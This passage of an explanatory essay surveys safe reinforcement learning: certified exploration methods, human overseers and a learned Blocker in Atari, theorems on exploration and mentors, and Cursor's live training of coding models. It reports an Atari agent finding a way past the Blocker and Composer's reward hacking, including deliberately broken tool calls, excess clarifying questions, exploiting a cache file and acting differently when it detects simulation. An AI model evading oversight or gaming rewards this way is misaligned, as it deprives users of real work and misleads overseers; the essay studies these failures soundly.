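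Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy SBSRL selects has an expected cost of at most d on the real machine. The proof works because, if there are enough samples, at least one is probably within a small distance ζ of the real machine everywhere. The policy costs at most d − Δ in that sample, and the real machine can add at most Δ, where

Δ = ζ × √(number of state variables) × T² × (largest cost per step) / (size of random disturbances)

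and T is the number of steps in an episode. For a machine with four state variables, 100 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step and disturbances of 0.1, Δ is 200,000 times ζ. Even if the closest sample is within 0.0001 of the real machine, Δ is 20, which uses up most of a cost limit of 25.

If B, the bound on the error in the designers' prior model, is 2, the proof also requires almost 9,000 samples to reach 95% confidence for this machine, even in its most favourable case. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes. They describe the required number as a worst case and report that far fewer were enough in practice. That may well be true, but the theorem doesn't guarantee safety at 30 samples, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

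The guarantee also requires that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that B is a true bound, and that at least one policy is safe by some margin in every version of the machine that the prior knowledge allows. It covers only expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the limit.

### Results in simulation and on a race car

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible performance. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both tasks. This comparison is the best evidence for the method because the two versions differ only in whether they account for disagreement between models.

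Gaussian processes become too slow for more complicated machines, so Vignola and colleagues also built a version with five neural networks, which their theorems don't cover. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including one from Safety Gym, with 25 runs of each, and it stayed within the limit throughout online training. However, it had first learned from recorded data, and the policy that collected that data may have been unsafe.

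The hardware test used SOOPER's set-up, a remote-controlled car and a target behind some tyres. A safe but mediocre policy first drove the car for 25,000 steps, about seven minutes at 60 steps a second, to collect initial training data for the networks. SBSRL then trained on the car for 75 episodes, and the team repeated the experiment three times. The car earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within its safety limit, while a version that used only the average prediction was less safe during training.

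The cost was the energy the car lost in collisions, so the limit allowed minor contact with the tyres. That is reasonable for a toy car and a tyre, but a test near people would need a much stricter definition of cost. The published curves also average the three repetitions, so they could hide a single bad episode. Someone also had to put the car back at the start each time, and Vignola and colleagues say the method has yet to be extended to robots that can't rely on such resets.

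### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, switches to a cautious fallback when costs accumulate. It needs much the same starting knowledge as SBSRL. However, SBSRL must find a policy that is safe by itself before the episode begins, while SOOPER can deploy a policy that would be unsafe alone, since the fallback takes over partway through.

SOOPER also uses the fallback in training. It trains a policy meant to outperform the fallback inside a learned model, where an episode ends as soon as an action would trigger the fallback. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected from that point. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback only where it can safely collect more reward on its own.

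Wendl and colleagues also prove a limit on the total reward a robot using SOOPER loses over all of its learning. SBSRL's proof covers only how good the final policy is and how many episodes the robot needs to find it. SOOPER's guarantee is more useful for a robot that has to work while it learns.

In Vignola and colleagues' simulated tests, SBSRL earned more reward than SOOPER while also staying safe. They also argue that exploration bonuses like SOOPER's need careful tuning. Four people, including Wendl, worked on both papers, so the comparison is unlikely to have used a poor implementation of SOOPER.

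### Cheaper certificates

The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows roughly with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. This is a problem for robots with little computing power on board, such as a Mars rover. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, divides the terrain into cells and keeps running totals for each one. A new measurement changes only the totals of cells within a distance λ, so an update takes the same time however much data the rover has collected.

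The error bound for each cell has the form

Lλ + a term for noise

More data shrinks the noise term but not Lλ, because averaging over neighbouring points smooths out real differences between them. With L = 2 and λ = 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.2. On the cornering robot's scale, that would keep the robot from reaching the last 0.1 metres per second of safe speed.

Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, reconstructed from orbital images, with slopes above 29° counted as unsafe. It explored in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, and entered no unsafe cells, while the earlier method entered one. They also report that it certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for the earlier method. The larger count can't refer to distinct safe cells, because the grid has only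 1,600 cells and about a sixth of them were unsafe, so the claim about coverage is harder to trust than the saving in time.

CoLSafe-MDP limits danger in every state the rover visits, rather than expected cost over an episode. This suits a machine that nobody can repair, but the method assumes that the destination of each move is known and only the ground is uncertain. It also needs more measurements than the older method, and a real rover would have to drive somewhere to take each one.

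### Whether the bounds are valid

The safety certificates in these methods are valid only if the model's bounds contain the true values. Fiedler and colleagues found that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt had set β, which determines the width of the bounds, by a rule of thumb instead of using a value that the theory supports. Those implementations lose the safety guarantee, even if the papers describing them include the proof.

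The choice of β can determine whether a robot explores at all. Suppose the cornering robot's estimated margin at 1.3 metres per second is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If β is 2, the lower bound is 0.2 and the robot may go up to 1.4 metres per second. If β is 4, the lower bound is zero and it may go no faster than 1.3. This gives engineers a reason to prefer a smaller β, whether or not it is valid. Fiedler and colleagues say that the older theoretical bounds are often so wide that they prevent any exploration.

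If errors follow a bell curve, a β of 2 gives each lower bound about a 97.5% chance of being correct. But SafeOpt needs all its bounds to hold at once, for every setting and at every stage of learning. If the errors at 50 settings were independent, the chance that all 50 lower bounds were correct would be only 28%. (Errors at neighbouring settings tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher.) Mistakes can also last, because SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between each new interval and all the earlier ones, as *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) describes. If one lucky measurement makes a lower bound too high, that bound never comes down again.

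Fiedler and colleagues propose three repairs. Real-β-SafeOpt computes β from newer theory:

β = norm of f + a term for noise and data collected so far

Earlier tests of a closely related formula found that its bounds were often not much wider than those from the usual rules of thumb, so a robot can explore with them. The weak point is the norm, which measures how complicated f is relative to the chosen Gaussian process. An engineer may know roughly how quickly grip falls with speed, but hardly anyone could estimate this norm from knowledge of tyres.

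The second algorithm, LoSBO, relies on the Lipschitz constant for safety and needs no bound on the norm. It also outperformed existing methods in tests on several kinds of function. The third, LoS-GP-UCB, is for machines with more settings. SafeOpt searches a fixed grid, which would contain ten billion combinations for ten settings with ten values each.

LoSBO is the most convincing of the three, because people can use physics and measurements to assess a Lipschitz constant, though they may still get it wrong. CoLSafe-MDP makes a similar choice. The proofs for SBSRL and SOOPER, both from 2026, still assume a known bound on the norm. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants for robots and for automated deep brain stimulation, where a bound that is too narrow could harm a patient.

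### No safe start, or no safe path

These methods cannot make the first trial safe unless somebody already knows a safe place to begin. Yang and colleagues' algorithm stops in its first round if the initial zone is empty. Murali and colleagues observe that without a safe starting set, nothing would constrain the agent's first action. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge, since no data could then certify any policy. In practice, the safe starting point comes from old records, a cautious policy already tried, or a simulator, which brings back the sim-to-real gap.

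A robot that starts safely may still never reach its best safe settings. Suppose that a robot arm shakes dangerously between 1.7 and 2.0 metres per second but runs smoothly again from 2.0 to 2.5, where it would be most productive. A measurement at one speed certifies an unbroken range of speeds around it, so any measurement below 1.7 that certified 2.1 would also certify 1.8, which is unsafe. If L is correct, no measurement can do this, and the arm will never get past 1.7 however long it explores.

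*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore aims for the best setting within reach. SBSRL's proof of good performance likewise covers only policies that the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Vignola and colleagues note that a smaller safety allowance can sometimes join regions that a larger one keeps apart, so a more accurate model may let the robot cross between them, except where the gap itself is dangerous.

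*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) presents a method that can reach separate regions, but it requires a larger and more informative set of safe starting points. Yang and colleagues instead start again inside the other region. For the robot arm, someone would already have to know that 2.2 metres per second is safe and be able to get the arm there without lingering at 1.8. They could not tell from measurements below 1.7 whether the higher speed was worth the effort.

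## Human supervisors and the limits of learning without help

A person can watch a learning agent and stop it even when nobody can list the dangers in advance and no model can certify that the agent's next action is safe. The person only needs to recognise a danger when the agent is about to cause it.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human oversight of a learning agent on three Atari games. They counted an action as catastrophic if the overseer would never accept it, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive slowly while it is learning, but it may not hit a pedestrian even once.

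### A person who blocks and a program that takes over

At each step, the overseer saw the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Two of the researchers did this for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up.

The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions a person would block. The Blocker took over from the person and checked every action for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. It works like a shield but learns from examples instead of following written rules. The researchers set it to err on the side of blocking, since wrongly blocking a safe action only slows the agent down.

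| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| *Space Invaders* | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| *Road Runner* | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | One per 10,000 frames |

Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In *Road Runner*, the unsupervised agent died about once every 200 frames. Supervision cut deaths by a factor of 50 but did not prevent them all.

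Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophic actions without blocking them. Those agents learned more slowly and never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the main reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes. The attempts continued when the agent always chose its most probable action, but stopped when the researchers also switched off learning. While it was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Such an agent has to repeat an accident occasionally to keep avoiding it, so the Blocker has to stay on.

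### Why *Road Runner* resisted

In *Road Runner*, the player runs away from a coyote. Learning agents tend to discover that dying at a precise moment makes them repeat part of Level 1, where they can score more than on the harder Level 2. The game therefore rewarded the deaths that the overseers were trying to prevent.

An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent began to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker didn't stop this, presumably because the screen looked different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

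The agent got past the Blocker without needing to understand it. It tried many actions at random, and its reward reinforced the ones the Blocker failed to stop. Over millions of frames, this amounts to a search for the Blocker's mistakes, much as training in a simulator is a search for the simulator's errors.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their labels for the 20,000 frames. A new Blocker trained on the corrected labels let through one death per 10,000 frames instead of one per 500. It is encouraging that such a quick fix worked, but a few mistakes by two attentive people had made the Blocker far less safe.

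The *Pong* Blocker did much better. It even stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to enter the forbidden zone. But the zone is a single strip of the screen, so the Blocker had only one simple thing to learn.

A real application would need an extremely reliable Blocker. After mastering *Pong*, the agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, or 1,000 times in 100 million frames. A Blocker that misses 0.1% of attempts would let one through. This reliability would also be hard to verify, because a Blocker that catches all 500 catastrophic actions in a test could still be missing as many as 0.6% of attempts.

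### What the supervision costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time it takes to judge one action, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of actions the overseer sees for each catastrophic one. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours.

Suppose that a more complicated danger needs 500 examples and that the overseer takes one second per action.

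| Catastrophic actions | Actions to watch | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 14 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 million | 58 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 500 million | 16 years |

In eight-hour shifts, the 58 days become 174. The rarest disasters, which are often the worst, need the most supervision.

The formula also implies that a well-behaved agent takes longer to supervise. Once the *Pong* agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose from 166 to about 100,000. If the team had started with an agent that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

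Each example is also a real emergency, unless it comes from a simulator. An overseer who misses one catastrophic action in 500 has a 63% chance of letting at least one happen while collecting 500 examples.

Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the overseer's labour. An agent could seek out catastrophes in a simulator, so that the overseer sees more of them per hour. The overseer could explain why an action is catastrophic instead of only blocking it. Or a program could alert the overseer only when the agent is near danger or in an unfamiliar situation, though it must never fail to do so when a new kind of catastrophe is close.

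### Robots that need less correction

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) tries to teach agents to avoid irreversible states with as few safety labels as possible. It criticises other safe-learning methods for assuming that a label is available for every state at every step of training.

More recently, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, automated most of the help. Their robot arm learned five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A scheduling program repeatedly gave control of the arm to the learning policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a recorded successful movement, or a program that carries out the task with preset movements. The scheduler learned from the results and received a small penalty for using either form of help. It also had to leave the policy unassisted at regular intervals, because otherwise it could not have detected the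 policy's improvement.

On average, a person controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which an operator makes routine corrections. The new method also succeeded more often after training, about 90% of the time compared with 84%.

This is a large saving, but much of it comes from knowledge that people supplied beforehand. The automated helpers and the person together controlled the arm for 56% of training. When the team removed the program with the preset movements, success fell to zero on both tasks tested.

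The figure of 0.77% also leaves out the time somebody spends standing by. In a ring-moving task, training took 131 minutes and the person had control for only about 24 seconds, but a takeover could have been needed at any moment. Most takeovers happened early in training, when the policy could still get the arm into unsafe states. Lin and colleagues measured task success and human effort. They did not measure how many dangerous actions got through, so their results are evidence that human help can take less effort, but only indirect evidence that exploration can be safer.

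### Why a learner that must not miss anything gets destroyed

Helping an agent takes a lot of supervisors' time, so it would be useful to know whether a capable enough agent could learn without help. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with one desirable guarantee cannot do this safely.

The guarantee is called asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

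V\*(history so far) − V(history so far) → 0

with probability 1. Here V is the future reward that the agent can expect under its own policy, and V\* is what the best possible policy would get from the same position. An environment is computable if a computer program can calculate its probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. The researchers scale rewards so that a value of 1 means the highest possible reward forever.

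This standard seems modest because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. A robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs meets it, since no policy could do better from there. A weak version requires only that the shortfall vanish on average over time, and a slightly weaker theorem applies to it.

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing actions. Suppose the robot on the landing finds a lever, pulls it ten times with no effect, and never pulls it again. In a second world, identical except that the eleventh pull brings the highest possible reward forever, the robot would have the same experience and also stop after ten pulls. It would then fall short of the best policy forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

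The same argument works for any number of pulls. It also works for any plan that a program can describe, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often.

If one of those plans is to go down the stairs, the agent will try that too. If each attempt carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of surviving infinitely many attempts is zero.

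The robot can avoid destruction only if it permanently loses access to the danger, for example because someone locks it in an empty room. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent with normal abilities in the real world could always find some way to destroy itself. So the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

The ε-greedy robot whose randomness shrank as 1/t was also certain to fall, but a designer could have blamed its crude method. The theorem covers much more sophisticated explorers, including agents that explore only when they expect to learn a lot. Its proof also applies to any event that would show up in the agent's history, not only destruction. So if the agent's sensors can register an injured bystander, the agent will eventually injure one unless it loses the ability to.

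### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. A robot that already had such rewards would lose nothing by ignoring the lever. The assumption is easy to accept for the real world, and the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without it.

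Requiring an agent to do well in every computable environment is a much stronger demand. It includes absurd worlds in which an otherwise useless lever brings an enormous reward on the eleventh pull. A designer who knows enough about levers to exclude those worlds no longer requires success in every computable environment, so the proof no longer applies. The engineers with the water tank were in this position, since they knew the limits on the flow and only needed the learner to save energy. Few practical systems need more than a narrow goal like that.

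The theorem also gives no deadline. An agent could test the stairs so rarely that the building falls down first.

An agent can also avoid this fate by choosing the best action according to its current beliefs, though this gives no guarantee for every possible world. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a safe button, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and an uncertain one, which gives 0 now but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. At the start, the agent believes there is a 25% chance that the uncertain button already works. By trying it once and returning to the safe button if it fails, the agent can expect an average reward of 0.5875, which is better than 0.5, so the trial is worthwhile. If the button fails in a later trial at step 100, the agent becomes about 99% sure that it will never work. The expected average with another trial is then at most about 0.455,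 so the agent stops exploring.

An agent that avoids dangerous experiments may miss something wonderful. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out. He was right not to jump. The theorem is best read as a reason for designers to stop asking for asymptotic optimality, not as proof that every learning agent is doomed.

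### Letting a mentor take the risks

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor can be a person or an existing program that people trust.

Mentee starts with beliefs about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves. At each step it either takes the action that looks best on those beliefs or lets the mentor act. To decide, it estimates how much its beliefs would change if it watched the mentor for m steps. In simplified form, the probability of deferring is an average over every m of

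min(1, η × expected information gain / m)

where η is a number that the designers choose. A single step gets half the weight in the average, two steps get a sixth, and longer periods get less. Since Mentee starts with only a limited amount to learn, the expected gain shrinks over time and so does the probability of deferring.

The researchers prove that this probability falls to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee can expect at least as much future reward as the mentor would get from the same position. They do not bound how many times Mentee asks for help or how long it takes to catch up with the mentor.

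A simplified Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that deducted 30 points a step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps and scored more than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues warn that it could still destroy itself when it acts alone if it wrongly believes that a dangerous action is good. Mentee's performance guarantee would still hold after such an accident, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor could do starting from the same situation after the accident.

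### Delegating when an action might be a trap

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter measure called regret, the difference between the reward the agent gets and the reward the best policy would have gotten from the start. Regret therefore includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap.

Without help, no agent can guarantee low regret, even in a very simple case. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 each time it is pressed and the other ends all reward forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, any rule it follows will do badly in at least one of the two possible worlds. If an advisor presses the rewarding button once, the agent learns which one is safe.

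Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and drops any that become very improbable. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action in that situation under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor and watches what the advisor does.

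The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. The advisor can therefore be quite mediocre, and the agent can learn to do much better than the advisor.

If the agent plans over roughly H steps, its total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and the number of times it delegates to its supervisor grows no faster than H^(1/4). When H rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the bound on regret per step falls by a factor of ten. The bound on delegations rises only tenfold over the same range, so supervising the agent would take very little effort.

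Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5, so going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 multiplies them by at least 1,000. The proof requires a finite number of states and assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. These conditions suit a small, well-understood machine better than a robot in a city.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of possible worlds. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the chance of surviving all T steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. They want both this difference and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to go to zero as T grows.

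They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose a million situations are spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but learning which one doesn't help in any other section. An agent that asks the mentor 100 times learns about at most 1% of the sections and has to guess in the rest. If a wrong guess carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of death on average, the agent will make about half a million wrong guesses and have roughly a four in a million chance of survival, although the mentor would certainly have survived.

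The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a family simple enough for ordinary online learning. The proof also needs an assumption called local generalisation:

extra risk from copying the mentor's action in another situation ≤ L × distance between the situations

where L is a fixed number. The agent keeps a set of candidate rules and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks at random now and then to keep learning. It also asks whenever the present situation is far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the action it is considering. The agent therefore makes few mistakes, and each one adds little risk because the agent never strays far from a case it knows.

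The total risk can shrink as the number of steps grows, because an agent set up for a longer run uses a stricter test of what counts as familiar.

A useful robot must do more than avoid catastrophe, which it may be able to do just by never moving. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the method to earning reward. They let the agent and the mentor start in the same place and act separately, then compare their total rewards. If the agent falls into a trap, all the reward the mentor would have gone on to earn counts against it. They prove that the average shortfall per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help both go to zero, even when the agent never sees the same situation twice.

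However, the agent only learns to perform as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's can become nearly optimal with a mediocre advisor. The rate of asking also falls very slowly when a situation takes many features to describe. The 2025 paper's bound on this rate shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows how quickly the bound falls but not how often a real agent would ask.

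| Features | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | Share of steps with a question, 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

With ten features, the share does not fall to 10% until the agent has taken 10²² steps. These are worst-case bounds, and real problems may take fewer steps, but they suggest that an agent that becomes self-sufficient in theory could need a mentor for as long as it operates.

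### Whether the mentor is safe and in time

All these proofs depend on the mentor. Kosoy's advisor must never step into a trap, which is hard for a person who may have to give thousands of answers.

The other bounds hold for any mentor because they only compare the agent with that mentor. If a surgeon would lose one patient in 1,000 through error, an agent that matches the surgeon exactly will too. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 paper and argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to drop the application.

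Acting safely is also different from recognising danger. Cohen and colleagues think blocking is the better method if an overseer can spot every risky action, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they expect that in complex environments people avoid many dangerous actions only because they would never think of them, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed one. For example, a pilot who has flown safely for years without knowing what some strange combination of controls would do could be a good mentor for Mentee, but would be a poor overseer for an agent that tries such combinations.

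A mentor can help only if the agent asks, so the agents in both papers on asking for help need a way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. In *Road Runner*, the corner at the top of the screen looked different from the Blocker's examples, so a program that called a person whenever the screen looked unfamiliar might have caught the new trick, at least the first time. But the measure has to reflect danger and not just appearance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps once it is wider than 3 mm. An agent that had seen only 3 mm spots and judged by appearance would find a 3.1 mm spot familiar, so it wouldn't ask for help.

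The proofs also assume that the mentor answers before the situation changes. The overseers in *Pong* needed 0.8 seconds per action, even in a slowed-down game. That delay is no problem for a cooling plant that changes its settings every five minutes, but a fusion controller makes 8,000 decisions in those 0.8 seconds. The safety driver in the learning car could keep up only because the car moved slowly.

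An overseer who responds quickly may still be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment, such as by moving the paddle up in *Pong*. They note that losing a point in the game is different, because the decisive mistake often happens hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent that kind of disaster, the overseer has to understand the task well enough to see where a harmless-looking move will lead. People who only rate an agent's actions afterward, as the users of a coding assistant do, are even less able to prevent harm because they can't block an action before it happens.

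## A coding assistant that learns from its live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two language models on their users' interactions with them. One, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The other, Composer, takes a request in ordinary English and works on it over many steps. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Composer can edit files, run commands on the computer and search the web. Both models learn live, meaning that their policies change in response to the results of their actions in the real world. The users supervise this learning and also put up with its mistakes.

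### Suggestions that wait for approval

A Tab suggestion has no effect until the programmer presses the Tab key. This makes Tab easier to supervise than the Atari agents, whose actions took effect unless an overseer intervened.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simple version of its reward. Tab gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

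0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab goes on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

Training uses a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the model's weights to raise its average reward J:

∇J = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. Training therefore makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The method needs some randomness because the model can only learn how people respond to a suggestion by showing it to them. A bad trial usually distracts a programmer only briefly.

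The average E covers actions chosen by the current policy, so the data should come from the current model. Suppose that programmers accept 30% of suggestions of a certain kind. The average reward is 0.05, so training makes Tab offer them more often. Tab begins to offer them in less suitable places, where programmers accept only 10% and the average reward is −0.15. A trainer that kept reusing the old records, which contain none of these new cases, would push Tab to offer such suggestions even more often. To get fresh data, Cursor has to release the new version to users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collect the data for the next one.

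The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers benefited mostly from seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

### A new version every five hours

Composer can make many edits and run many commands before the user judges the result. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Composer learns from those judgments.

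Cursor releases a checkpoint to users, collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from their interactions with it, and converts their reactions into rewards. A training program then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Before releasing the new version, the team tests whether it has become significantly worse. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

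Composer learns most of its skills in simulation before this stage. Code is well suited to simulation because a simulated computer can run the same programs as a real one. The simulated computers are isolated virtual machines, and a separate program controls their internet access, so a bad command is unlikely to affect anyone.

The user is much harder to simulate, so Composer's sim-to-real gap comes mainly from differences between simulated and real users. In CursorBench, the median request is only 390 characters, while the median solution changes 181 lines of code. A programmer leaves a lot unsaid in such a request, and a simulated user would have to react to the result as that programmer would. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge promising research on simulated users but argue that any such model introduces errors that training on real users avoids.

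Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that earn more reward there.

One disadvantage of live training is that Composer gets only one attempt at each user's request. In simulation, it can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, and the training program can compare the results. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure to Cursor, says another disadvantage is that a failed live attempt gives a customer a bad experience, while a failed simulated one wastes some computing time. Cassano points out that live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people would stop using a bad one and it would then get no feedback. The robots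 that used SOOPER also had to start with a reasonable policy, but theirs had to be safe, whereas Composer's has to be good enough to keep its users.

### What the tests measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
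| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Cursor measured them itself, and its report leaves out the number of users, the original rates and the margins of error. The first two are also small. If 10% of requests led to a dissatisfied follow-up before, and the change is relative, about 9.7% would afterwards.

A larger problem is that the first measure can improve while the assistant becomes less useful. Suppose Composer edits code in response to 80 out of 100 requests and users keep 60 of those edits, or 75%. If it stopped making the 20 riskiest edits, 10 of which users would have kept, users would keep 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%, but they would lose 10 edits they wanted. Cursor's reward did at one point encourage Composer to avoid risky edits.

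### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking by Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose, so that the example would never earn a negative reward. ("On purpose" here means only that the calls were a learned way of avoiding the penalty.)

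This can happen even though a discarded example teaches the model nothing directly. Each genuine attempt that failed received a negative reward, which made similar attempts less likely, but nothing did the same for broken calls. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, broken calls could become more common as genuine attempts became rarer. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

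The second case was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Asking is often right, such as when a request is ambiguous, but a good reward would at some point score another question lower than an attempt. Because of a quirk, Cursor's reward never did. Without a correction, Composer would have edited code less and less often. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, and the editing rate stabilised.

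Ordinary tests before each release could easily miss a trend like this. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a test for models that edit code when they should only answer a question, but a model that edits too little would do well on it. Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a slow decline. If the editing rate fell by 0.5% with every release, no single comparison would look alarming. But with a release every five hours, the rate would fall by about half over the 144 releases in 30 days (0.995¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.49). A comparison with a fixed older version would reveal the decline much sooner.

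In both cases, users encountered the behaviour before Cursor corrected it, because the training data came from their sessions. The process resembles how the *Road Runner* agent got past the Blocker, but Composer's trials took place in paying customers' working sessions. The harm here was only a wasted call or an unnecessary question.

### When a live failure is as good as a bug report

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from collecting data to calculating the reward may have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object. Each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

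Cursor's later experience weakens the first half of this argument. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes two hacks from simulated training on artificial tasks, such as rebuilding a feature deleted from a program. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the definition of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Automated monitoring tools helped the team find and diagnose both problems, so these hacks also served as bug reports, without any user having to encounter them first.

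The second half is true of some failures. A broken tool call is usually obvious, inconveniences the user only slightly and does no lasting damage. If thousands of people run into one on the same day, Cursor can find the cause and release a fix within hours.

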